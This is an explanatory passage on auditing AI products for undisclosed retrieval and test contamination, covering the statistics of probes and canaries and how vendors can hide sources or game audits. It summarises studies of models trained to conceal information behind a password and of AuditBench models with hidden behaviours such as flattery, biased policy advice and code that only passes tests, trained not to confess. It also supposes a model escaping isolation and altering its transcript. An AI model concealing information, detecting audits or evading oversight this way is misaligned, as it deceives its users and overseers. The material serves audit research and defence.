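The effect on the whole test was much smaller. If accuracy fell by 15 points on 3.4 per cent of the questions, the overall score would fall by about half a point. That could still change the order of two closely matched models. Turning on search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score, so the Hugging Face copies explain only a small part of that gain.

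Other sites may have contributed too. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages that copy or discuss the questions could explain the difference, but so could newer pages with legitimate information. The date filter was also imperfect, because some pages lack dates.

### When the score hides the leak

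Matching web addresses, as Han and colleagues did, shows that a product found a page about the test but not whether the page contained the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical tests and distinguished pages that were only about a test from pages that contained its answers. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and page visits they could read in full.

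The agent retrieved both the question and its answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. It got about 95 per cent of these right, compared with 87 per cent on the whole set. Merely coming across a page address associated with a test was a poor sign that the agent had benefited. On MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, it scored 88 per cent on questions where this happened and 93 per cent on the others.

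Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 per cent on a set of 149 HLE questions. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8 per cent) and its score on questions where no such address came up (20.8 per cent). But the agent retrieved the actual answer for only three questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the difference may come from partial clues or from easier questions.

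They also ran the first 100 MedQA questions through commercial products, with search on and off.

| Product | Questions with a leaked answer | Score with search | Score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60 | 99 | 97 |
| Step Deep Research | 9 | 93 | 92 |

Gemini's underlying model could already answer almost every question, so the leaked answers could raise its score only slightly. Somebody comparing only the scores would see gains of two points and one point, and would not know that Gemini had opened pages with the answers to 60 questions. Wang and colleagues discovered this because the products list the pages they visit, and a product that hid those addresses would have produced the same scores.

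### When a high closed-book score comes from memory

A high score on questions that seem to need web access doesn't prove that a supposedly offline model has hidden access. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long searches of the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, a model with public weights, answered 44.5 per cent of them with all its tools removed. With tools, it answered 73 per cent.

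Both figures count a question as correct if any of four attempts was right, so the model's average on a single attempt without tools could have been anywhere from about 11 to 44.5 per cent. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* leaves out this detail and reports that the model solved 44.5 per cent of the tasks from memory. Anyone comparing closed-book scores should check that the number of attempts was the same.

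To test models without relevant memories, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2 per cent without tools, while average scores with tools ranged from 28.0 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. If a hidden search tool had supplied MiniMax's closed-book answers to BrowseComp, it should also have found many of the new answers, so memory is a much better explanation.

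The new questions don't seem to have been harder to research. People using web search solved 30 per cent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 per cent of the new ones, and took about as long on each set.

A low score doesn't show that a test stayed closed, either, because a hidden search tool that works badly could lower a model's score. Fan and colleagues gave models a search tool for a fixed collection of documents, then removed every document that supported the right answers. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0 per cent, far below its score without search. The useless results apparently kept it from giving answers it could have given from memory.

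### Comparing old questions with new ones

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model that its vendor describes as offline. The evaluator takes 200 questions from a test published in 2024 and writes 400 new, unpublished ones in the same style. Half of the new questions concern facts as old as those in the published test, and half concern last month's events. All have short answers that are hard to guess. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four invented models.

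| Model | Published questions | New questions, old facts | New questions, last month's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| B | 45 | 31 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 35 |
| D | 97 | 96 | 97 |

Model A probably has broad knowledge and no search tool. It does equally well on old facts whether or not the questions are public, and it gets almost no questions about last month right. Its score of 45 per cent on the published test is no reason for suspicion.

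Model B scores 14 points lower on the new questions about old facts. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, from roughly 5 to 23 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model may have learned the published questions in training. A hidden search tool would fit less well, since it should also have helped with last month's facts.

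The new questions could be harder, though. To check, the evaluator can ask people to try both the old and new questions, as Fan and colleagues did. The evaluator should also write both sets by the same method. *Test of Time*, by Zhang, Dev and colleagues, found that after the cutoff, scores on questions written by a language model could change very differently from scores on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. A gap in scores between old and new questions may therefore come partly from how the questions were written.

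Model C shows a similar gap, but it also answers 35 per cent of the questions about last month. It is clearly getting recent information, probably through a search tool. Its higher score on the published questions could come from copies of the test online or from training. To find out, the evaluator would need to see which pages the model opened.

Model D answers almost every question correctly, including questions that have never been online. The evaluator most likely left the answer key where the model could read it. Angulo and colleagues suggest planting canaries in the answer key to catch this. The evaluator could put a false key on the test machine, with a wrong but plausible figure for each answer, and keep the real key elsewhere for marking. If the model starts giving the false figures, it has read the file.

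The new questions lose some value after the first test, because sending them to a commercial model also gives them to its provider. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. An evaluator who plans to repeat the comparison should hold back some questions.

### What published evaluations disclose

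Most readers of a score can't run such a comparison, so they depend on the published account of the test. To see how much these accounts include, Angulo and colleagues collected 41 documents: AI companies' reports on their own models, papers introducing new tests, and reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the taxonomy separately examined the first capability score in the text of each document. They recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight kinds of information about that score.

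After exclusions, 38 documents remained. In 21 of them, the model could have reached something outside its weights during the test. Eight of the 21 (38 per cent) at least mentioned precautions against acquired contamination, but only one (5 per cent) reported them fully, even though a clear statement about network access alone would have been enough. None of the 38 documents addressed all five types of contamination.

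These percentages are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents used to measure agreement, weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight kinds of information, where 1 is perfect agreement. The zeros are partly misleading because kappa can be very low when nearly every document omits a given kind of information, even if both coders notice the omission.

The coders disagreed more seriously about acquired contamination, giving the same code only 55 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. More than half of their remaining disputes were about whether the model could have reached any outside source. An author of the study settled the disputed cases by going back to the documents. Different decisions on those cases could have put the share of documents with full reporting anywhere from 0 to 45 per cent.

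Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form to accompany each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Suppose an evaluator turned off the network and reviewed the transcripts but did not monitor the isolation from outside. If the model could have tried to break out, the evaluator would have to enter "unknown" for acquired contamination under the form's rules, because a model that escaped might also have altered its transcript.

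## How much a positive or a null result proves

A positive result can come from a hidden search tool, but also from a lucky guess, a leaked answer or an unusual system prompt. A null result may mean only that the test was too small. To judge how much either result proves, the auditor has to estimate how likely it would be with a hidden source and how likely without one.

### From an alarm to a probability

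A test's sensitivity is the share of services with a hidden source that it flags. Its specificity is the share of honest services that it passes. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the sensitivity divided by the share of honest services that the test flags.

Jiang and colleagues' embedding test was right about 81 per cent of the time on one question collection when they tried it on GPT-5 without using knowledge of the model or the database. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 81 per cent, it flags 19 per cent of honest services, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3.

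Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what the auditor believed before the test:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds that a service hides a source are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 5 per cent of services hide retrieval, the odds before the test are 5/95, or 0.053. An alarm raises them to 0.224, a probability of about 18 per cent.

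If 50 of 1,000 services hide retrieval, the test flags about 40 of them and about 180 of the 950 that don't. Only about 18 per cent of the flagged services hide retrieval, although the test classifies about 81 per cent of all services correctly.

| Probability before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 65% | 9% |
| 50% | 81% | 19% |

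The starting probability is often the hardest number to justify. According to a figure cited by Jiang and colleagues, more than 30 per cent of business uses of language models include retrieval. Many vendors disclose this, so the share with undisclosed retrieval should be lower. An auditor without a good estimate can report the result for several starting probabilities, as in the table.

Accuracy alone also doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. On equal numbers of honest and dishonest services, a test with 95 per cent sensitivity and 67 per cent specificity is right 81 per cent of the time, as is a test with 67 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. But if the starting probability of dishonesty is 5 per cent, an alarm from the first test is right 13 per cent of the time, and an alarm from the second 41 per cent. An auditor who wants to accuse someone therefore needs high specificity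 most.

The false positive rate limits how much a positive result can prove. If a test flags one honest service in five, the likelihood ratio of a positive result can't exceed 5, even if the test catches every hidden source. *API-TAIL* limits false positives to 10 per cent, which allows a ratio of up to 10. It applies this limit to every honest endpoint in its evaluation, because honest providers also differ in their system prompts, software and settings. It also requires the verdict to stay the same in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with new calibration samples.

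Repeating a test helps if the errors are independent. A second alarm from the 81 per cent test would raise the probability from 18 to 49 per cent, and a third to 80 per cent. But if a long system prompt caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the others too, and repeating the test adds almost no evidence.

### Why a random canary is stronger evidence

An auditor can measure a false positive rate in a laboratory, but the rate may be different for the product under test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the rate for ordinary membership tests of commercial models. The auditor would have to know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed text, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out.

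Trying the test on other texts doesn't reliably show how often it would wrongly flag the text in question. In one example, a model that never trained on a certain text still predicts it well, by chance, in half of all possible training runs, but always predicts other unseen texts poorly. The test would then wrongly flag that text half the time, even though it would make no mistakes on the others.

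Other researchers have proposed comparing a published work with unpublished drafts that can't be in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between naming her hero Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data includes reviews and fan pages.

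A random canary avoids both difficulties. In the locker-code example, a model that had never seen the sentence had a 1 in 2,000 chance of ranking the right code in its top five. In general, the false positive rate is at most k/N, where k is the number of top places that count as a success and N is the number of possible canaries. This bound holds without any knowledge of the model's training data, provided the choice of canary did not influence the model.

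The same reasoning applies to a canary in a retrieval store. The invented kite society had 180 million possible combinations of kite count and treasurer, so a correct guess is very unlikely. The remaining risk is that the answer leaked by some other route, such as the auditor's own browser or notes. Suppose a product with the suspected source would answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the auditor puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 900, which raises a starting probability of 5 per cent to 98 per cent. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 100, the probability rises only to 83 per cent. Better record-keeping would improve both figures by helping to rule out a leak, but a longer canary would not, because it only makes guessing harder.

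### Counting correct answers to fresh questions

Fresh-fact probes are usually easier to guess than canaries, so the auditor has to ask several. Suppose there are ten independent questions, and a model without the source has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each one. The probability of exactly k correct guesses is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Adding up the terms gives the chance of doing at least as well as a certain score.

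| Correct answers | Chance from guessing alone |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 65% |
| 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 or more | 7.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% |
| 6 or more | 0.015% |

Four correct answers would therefore be unusual for a model that is guessing. To work out the chance that the service is hiding a source, the auditor also has to consider how likely that score would be if it were hiding one, so the chance isn't simply 98.7 per cent.

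Suppose a model would answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly with a hidden search tool and 10 per cent without it. Each correct answer is then seven times as likely with the tool as without it (0.7/0.1), and each wrong answer is a third as likely (0.3/0.9). Four right and six wrong give a likelihood ratio of 7⁴/3⁶, or about 3.3, which is weaker evidence than one alarm from the embedding test. The ratio is low because a model with such a good tool would rarely get only four right. If the tool would raise the rate to only 40 per cent, the same score gives a ratio of about 22. With the 70 per cent tool, seven right and three wrong give a ratio of about 30,000.

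All these figures depend on the questions being independent. If ten seats in an election usually go the same way, a model that correctly guesses the national winner will get most of them right from that one guess. Rewordings of a question aren't independent either. Suppose the auditor asks each of the ten questions in three ways, and the model guesses the same four correctly every time. Treating all 30 answers as independent would put the chance of getting 12 right at 1 in 65,000, but the true figure is still about 1 in 78. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues, in their work on contaminated benchmarks, count all rewordings and repeated answers from one item as a single observation.

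### Testing many services or many question sets

Suppose an auditor gives the ten-question test to 100 honest services and flags any that gets four or more right. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰, or about 72 per cent. The risk also grows when an auditor keeps trying new question sets on a single honest service. After 20 sets, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent, so a report that mentions only the set that raised the alarm would be badly misleading.

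A simple correction is to divide the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5 per cent across 100 services, each test can have a false positive rate of at most 0.05 per cent, which requires six correct answers instead of four. This works even if the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

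The stricter rule, which requires six correct answers instead of four, misses more undisclosed sources. A search tool that answers 70 per cent of the questions would get at least four right 99 per cent of the time, but at least six only 85 per cent of the time. For a tool that answers 40 per cent, those chances are 62 and 17 per cent.

It's usually better to keep the threshold at four and retest every flagged service with ten new questions. An honest service would reach the threshold both times about 0.016 per cent of the time, which is nearly the same as its chance of reaching six once. The better tool would reach it both times 98 per cent of the time, and the weaker one 38 per cent. The retest adds little work, since only one or two of the 100 honest services should need it.

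An auditor may also run several kinds of test on one service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which checks resellers for model substitution, turns the results of its separate probes into one verdict with the Cauchy combination test. Each probe gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the service is honest. The method computes

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p))

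and converts the average back into a p-value, 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. Very small p-values have the most influence on T. The conversion is approximately right for small values even when the probes are related, as probes sent to one service often are. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.6 combine to about 0.029, so the two unremarkable results weaken the striking one. The auditor still needs a starting probability to turn this figure into a probability that the service hides something.

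### When nothing turns up

If a service gives a hit on a share p of probes, the chance of no hits in n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, which statisticians use for samples of more than about 30. With no hits in 300 probes, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the hit rate is below about 1 per cent. With no hits in ten, the exact formula gives a limit of 26 per cent, so the auditor could have missed a source that supplied one answer in five.

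The rule also shows how uncertain a test's false positive rate is. Fang and colleagues had no false positives in their first 16 checks of a model against itself, which, by the exact formula, is consistent with a true rate of up to 17 per cent. Their later checks of 28 models lower that limit to about 10 per cent, if those checks are independent.

Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three but also tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. An auditor should ask similar questions about a null result.

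The hit rate can understate how often the service uses its source. If a hidden search tool finds the answer only 60 per cent of the times it runs, a hit rate below 1 per cent means that it runs on fewer than about 1.7 per cent of requests. The tool may also run only for certain subjects, so three hundred questions about football would not reveal a store of court judgments.

Whether repeating a question helps depends on how the source works. If the software decides at random whether to search, asking the same question three times gives three chances to detect a search. If the decision depends on the question, asking 100 questions three times each counts as 100 requests, not 300, and the limit is 3 per cent.

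The result applies only to the accounts, wording, settings and dates of the test. Zhang and colleagues, who audited resellers, advise researchers not to rely on a single check, because providers switch the models behind their services. They recommend mixing a few test questions into normal use every day or every few thousand requests. The rule of three also assumes that a provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's, but a provider that recognises audits may not.

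### How large a test has to be

A clean result is worthless if the test can't detect anything. Zarzecki and colleagues ran Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates its own comparison texts, on four models and four collections of text, using 2,000 documents at a time. It missed all 16 cases in which the model had trained on the documents, so 16 of its 28 clean results were wrong.

In August 2026, Shihab and colleagues worked out when such a test has a chance of succeeding. They consider a benchmark in which a model trained on an unknown fraction α of the items. The auditor examines m of them without knowing which ones the model has seen. How well any test can do depends on the product

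α × ρ × √m

where ρ, the separability, measures how differently the model behaves on items it has and hasn't seen. To define it, let r be the probability of a certain response to a seen item divided by its probability for an unseen one. Then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over the responses to unseen items. If training leaves no trace in the responses, r is always 1 and ρ is zero, so no number of items will help. When the whole product is close to zero, no test can do noticeably better than raising alarms at random.

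An auditor usually can't calculate ρ but can measure the efficacy of a particular score, such as how well the model predicts each item. Efficacy (e) is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. It can't exceed ρ. If unseen items average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and seen items average 2.5, the efficacy is 1. If the model has seen 20 per cent of a benchmark, the benchmark's average score rises by only 0.1, and the auditor needs enough items to distinguish that rise from random variation.

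For a false positive rate of 5 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the planning formula is

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

The 2.486 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.841, the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to those two percentages. At an efficacy of 1, detecting a fraction of 20 per cent takes (2.486/0.2)², or about 155 items. Detecting 5 per cent takes about 2,470, because dividing the fraction by four multiplies the number of items needed by 16. Halving the efficacy quadruples both numbers.

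The formula also assumes that the auditor knows exactly how unseen items score. If the auditor has only 250 unseen items for comparison, the test needs 405 suspect items instead of 155, and in the 5 per cent case no number of suspect items would be enough.

In practice, the formula gave sample sizes that were too small. Shihab and colleagues tried it on six small models and their randomly split collections of Wikipedia and news text. Of the 12 combinations of model and collection, nine passed the blind-classifier check. For those nine, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for detecting a fraction of 20 per cent. The actual chance of detection at those sizes was 1 to 74 per cent, below the intended 80 per cent.

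The formula seems to be at fault, because the measured efficacy mostly carried over from one set of texts to another in the researchers' experiments. It assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a few dozen items, and the researchers' test was also more cautious than the formula assumes. They did not separate these two causes. In an earlier trial they added 40 per cent to the number of items, but two of the three tests still clearly fell short.

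They fixed this by simulating the whole test in advance. A program repeatedly draws scores from a calibration set, runs the real test on them with different numbers of items, and finds the smallest number at which the test detects the exposure at least 80 per cent of the time, with a margin for uncertainty. It then checks that number on unused calibration data and, if necessary, tries one and a half times or twice as many items. For GPT-Neo 125M and Wikipedia text, the formula had given 17 items, enough to detect the exposure 61 per cent of the time, while the simulation gave 48, which raised the detection rate to 90 per cent.

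In eight of the nine cases, the simulation gave an item count, and the chance of detection was between 78.5 and 92 per cent. It gave none for the ninth case, where the formula's 22 items detected the exposure only 1 per cent of the time.

Shihab and colleagues tried to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the fraction of items a model had seen. With 512 items, the minimum was always zero, whether or not the model had seen any of them. They estimate that certifying a fraction of 10 to 20 per cent would take about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each comparison group.

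### From training to occasional retrieval

Shihab and colleagues derived their result for training exposure, and their experiments used token probabilities from small models. The result applies only by analogy to a service that sometimes retrieves text. In that analogy, α is the share of requests on which retrieval runs, and the efficacy is how much retrieval changes a score such as an answer's similarity to the reference model's. If the efficacy were 3, the formula would give about 275 questions for retrieval on 5 per cent of requests and about 1,720 for retrieval on 2 per cent.

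These numbers are rough at best. The formula assumes that the auditor samples independent items and that the score distributions for affected and unaffected items stay the same whatever their proportions. But a product may search only when a question seems to need it, and its operator can change the retrieval system during the audit. To measure the efficacy, the auditor would also need examples of the product's answers with and without retrieval.

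The square root matters for signals such as wording or confidence, where an affected answer can look like an ordinary one. A beacon value or a canary rarely appears without a source, so one hit can be enough. If retrieval runs at random on 5 per cent of requests and always finds the planted fact, 32 separate probes have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one hit. A wording test with an efficacy of 1 would need about 2,470 probes for the same chance of detection. Auditors who suspect occasional retrieval should therefore ask mostly about facts that nobody could guess.

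### An invented audit with four kinds of evidence

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that its vendor describes as offline. The vendor names the underlying model, which has public weights and a declared training cutoff of January 2026. An auditor writes down the tests and thresholds in advance, then runs the tests from November 23 to 27 on both the product and an offline copy of the named model.

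| Test | Product | Offline copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff curve | Falls by half after January 2026, then stays level until November | Falls to almost zero after January 2026 |
| Ten questions about the previous week, each with a 10% chance of a correct guess | 6 right | 0 right |
| Random facts on five new public web pages | 4 right | 0 right |
| Random facts in 60 files on the hospital's shared drive | 0 right | 0 right |
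| Five random facts kept as controls | 0 right | 0 right |
| Similarity of ten answers about older facts to a separate run of the offline copy | 8 below the threshold | 1 below the threshold |

The auditor can validly multiply the tests' likelihood ratios together only if the tests go wrong independently. The curve and the ten fresh questions both concern recent news, so a mistake in how the auditor chose or worded the questions could affect both. A newer model would explain much of the curve and also make the older answers less similar to the offline copy's. A long system prompt could by itself produce a positive result on the similarity test.

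Adding weak tests can make a verdict less accurate. Jiang and colleagues combined three of their text tests by majority vote. For Llama 2 7B on one question collection, the tests were 89 to 92 per cent accurate alone, and the vote was 98 per cent accurate. For GPT-4o on another collection, the best test was 75 per cent accurate alone, but the vote was 62 per cent accurate because the other two tests were close to chance.

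The auditor starts with the web pages, which give the clearest evidence. Each page has its own subject and its own random answer, so guessing four of the five is practically impossible. Someone could have leaked the answers, but the controls were in the same sealed notes and the product answered none of them correctly. The auditor has no measurement of the chance that a leak included the page answers but not the controls, and judges it to be 1 in 500. If a product that reads the web would do this well 70 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.002, or 350. This raises the probability that the product reads the web from 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

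The fresh questions strengthen the case, because a leaked list of invented facts wouldn't contain last week's news. If the two results were independent, even a likelihood ratio of 20 for the news would raise the probability above 99 per cent. But one mistake could explain both results, such as a colleague pasting news articles and the marked pages into the test account while its memory was on. The auditor checks the account's history and finds nothing of the kind, but still uses the more cautious figure of 95 per cent. The curve and the similarity test are consistent with the conclusion, but the auditor doesn't count them again.

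The six correct answers out of ten also give a rough estimate of the source's success rate on such questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. For the shared drive, no hits in 60 separate files gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the hit rate.

The auditor could then write this finding:

Between November 23 and 27, 2026, the product correctly answered questions about events after its declared cutoff and reproduced random facts from four of five web pages that we had created for the test. An offline copy of the named model did neither. The product therefore very probably received text from the public web, either directly or through a stored copy, although the vendor describes it as offline. We can't tell who fetched the pages or whether the vendor knew. The product gave none of the facts we had planted in 60 files on the hospital's shared drive. For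 similar files and questions under the same test conditions, we have 95 per cent confidence that it would give a planted fact less than about 5 per cent of the time.

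## When the source is hidden on purpose or leaves no trace in answers

The hospital's auditor assumed that the product treated test questions like any other questions. A vendor that wants to hide a source has a reason to make the product treat them differently. An auditor can also miss some sources that nobody is hiding, because their effects don't show up in the answers.

### How a source can stay hidden

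A product can use its source rarely, for example only on certain subjects, for certain customers, or on a small random share of requests. It can also withhold what it gets from the source, perhaps because the system prompt forbids the model to mention recent events, or reword it so that no phrase matches the original. Or it may detect an audit and stop using the source until the audit ends.

A vendor that knew an auditor's questions could prepare for them, as Meta did when Japanese regulators searched its Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), internal documents show that Meta realised the regulators were using the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted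 the ads that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it also made the results that Meta believed regulators were viewing look cleaner.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case and calculate how easily a provider can cheat. Their auditor checks whether a system says yes equally often to two groups of people. With 400 test cases, half from each group, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

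To catch such changes, the auditor can include check questions whose ordinary answers are already known, for instance from asking them through a normal customer account. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance of catching it with k check questions is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question. Suppose 20 of the 400 questions are checks and the provider recognises none of them (q = 1). If it changes 2 answers, the auditor catches it about 10 per cent of the time. If it has to change 40, the auditor catches it 88 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent if it recognises half the checks (q = 0.5). A provider whose source affects few answers is therefore hard to catch, because it has few answers to falsify.

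Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer many more questions than the audit needs. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to fetch the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. A regulator could impose this procedure, but a customer can at best make the test look like ordinary use by writing new questions, sending them from ordinary accounts and spreading them over several weeks. Looking like ordinary use is also a goal of the test by Zhu and colleagues.

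### What each method can withstand

All five methods fail if the product detects every test question and answers it without using its source. The table shows how they perform against the other kinds of concealment.

| Method | Source used rarely | Content withheld | Content reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff probing | Weak | Fails | Works |
| Fresh facts | Works with enough questions | Mostly fails | Works |
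| Canaries | Works with enough questions | Fails | Works for invented facts, but not reliably for exact strings |
| Membership inference | Weak | Fails | Works if the questions ask about facts, not wording |
| Answer comparison | Weak | Weak | Works if the test compares meaning, not style |

Cutoff probing relies on averages, so it can miss a source that helps with only a few questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, a source that supplies perfect answers to 5 per cent of questions raises the average after the cutoff by only 0.1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.14 after its last drop in the news test, so a rise of 0.1 would not stand out. The method also cannot detect a source if the model declines every question about events after its declared cutoff, because it then produces the same curve as a model with no information about them.

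Fresh facts and canaries are better at detecting a source that the model rarely uses, because a single appearance in an answer can be enough. They also work when the model rewords its source, since a closing price or a treasurer's surname is the same in any sentence. Neither works if the product never reveals such facts, but then its customers can't get them either. A vendor that hides a search tool this way loses much of the tool's value for recent news, though the tool could still improve answers about older subjects.

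Models may also fail to withhold everything they were given. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests models that play a character while their input contains things the character can't perceive, such as a conversation out of earshot or in a language the character doesn't know. The open-weight models used this content in most replies, although most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived. In the forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues, models told to ignore later events kept about half of their advantage. An auditor who suspects withholding can therefore set open-ended tasks and request forecasts, in addition to asking direct questions. This may work if the model was instructed to withhold information, but software that deletes recent facts from finished answers could remove the clues too.

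Membership tests that look for exact wording are easy to disrupt. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could interfere with their test of training data by altering its outputs. Tests of retrieval stores based on questions about a document's content are harder to disrupt, as MEntA showed when the system rephrased queries and added noise. But they need several informative answers about one document, and a product that seldom retrieves that document may not give them.

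Comparing answers works least well when the model rarely uses the hidden source. Cai and colleagues compared a large Llama model's answers with a mixture in which 20 per cent came from a quantised copy. Their statistical test detected the mixture only about 5 per cent of the time, which was also its false positive rate. Retrieved text usually changes an answer more than quantisation does, but its effect is also diluted when few answers use it. A vendor can also attribute a difference to its technical settings, and may be right. Jia found that running the same weights at a different numerical precision noticeably changed one of the main measures in an audit.

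### Looking for signs of concealment

An auditor who can't extract the hidden information might still notice that a model is hiding something. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether a model's answers on unrelated subjects reveal this.

Researchers made language models conceal information about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user supplied a password. They retrained some models to do this and instructed others in the prompt. They then had both the concealing models and the original models write short stories unrelated to the hidden topic. A small language model, used as a classifier, learned to tell the two groups of stories apart. Half the stories in each test came from the original models, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

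For three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was 98 per cent accurate when the concealment came from retraining but only 63 per cent accurate when it came from an instruction. Retraining had made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive. The retrained models' stories contained an average of 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for the models that had only an instruction.

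An auditor wouldn't normally have labelled examples from the model under test, so Ashok and colleagues also trained the classifier only on other models and other hidden topics. It still detected retraining more than 95 per cent of the time, but missed the instruction in most cases. Even when trained on examples from the model under test, it was at most 73 per cent accurate on the instruction.

Ten computer science students also tried the task after studying labelled examples. They were right 70 per cent of the time for a retrained model and 64 per cent for a model given an instruction. In the second case, they agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance.

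The instruction was harder to detect in larger models. Ashok and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and gave the classifier examples from the same model each time. The classifier did no better than chance and classified every story the same way. Using a larger classifier didn't help. In a separate comparison of six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, retraining was easy to detect at every size, while the instruction left fainter traces in the larger models.

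This is a problem for auditors because vendors can easily add an instruction, and commercial products often run on large models. However, the experiment tested one kind of detector on one kind of writing, so another method might do better. Ashok and colleagues want developers to release their weights so that auditors can run a model without a hidden prompt. This would only partly help auditors detect an undisclosed source. They could test what information the model itself contains, but the weights don't include the vendor's search tool or document store.

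### AuditBench and the value of seeing inside

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's internals makes hidden behaviour much easier to find. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, giving four versions per behaviour.

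Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each version and then listed ten possible hidden behaviours. The investigation succeeded if one of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of version and set of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
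| Chat, plus many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful set-ups used an auxiliary model to write the varied inputs, and none required access to the tested model's internals. The five tools that did require it raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they made the results slightly worse on average.

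The investigator often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. In one case, a tool that reads the model's internal state pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of writing code that only passes the tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to use such tools more effectively. The results therefore don't show that a model's internals contain less information than its answers.

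The success rates also don't show that an ordinary customer would succeed more than half the time, because the best tools need features that many commercial services don't offer, such as raw text completion or control over the start of a reply. The 35.5 per cent success rate for ordinary chat is a closer guide to what a customer could achieve. And because every model had a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

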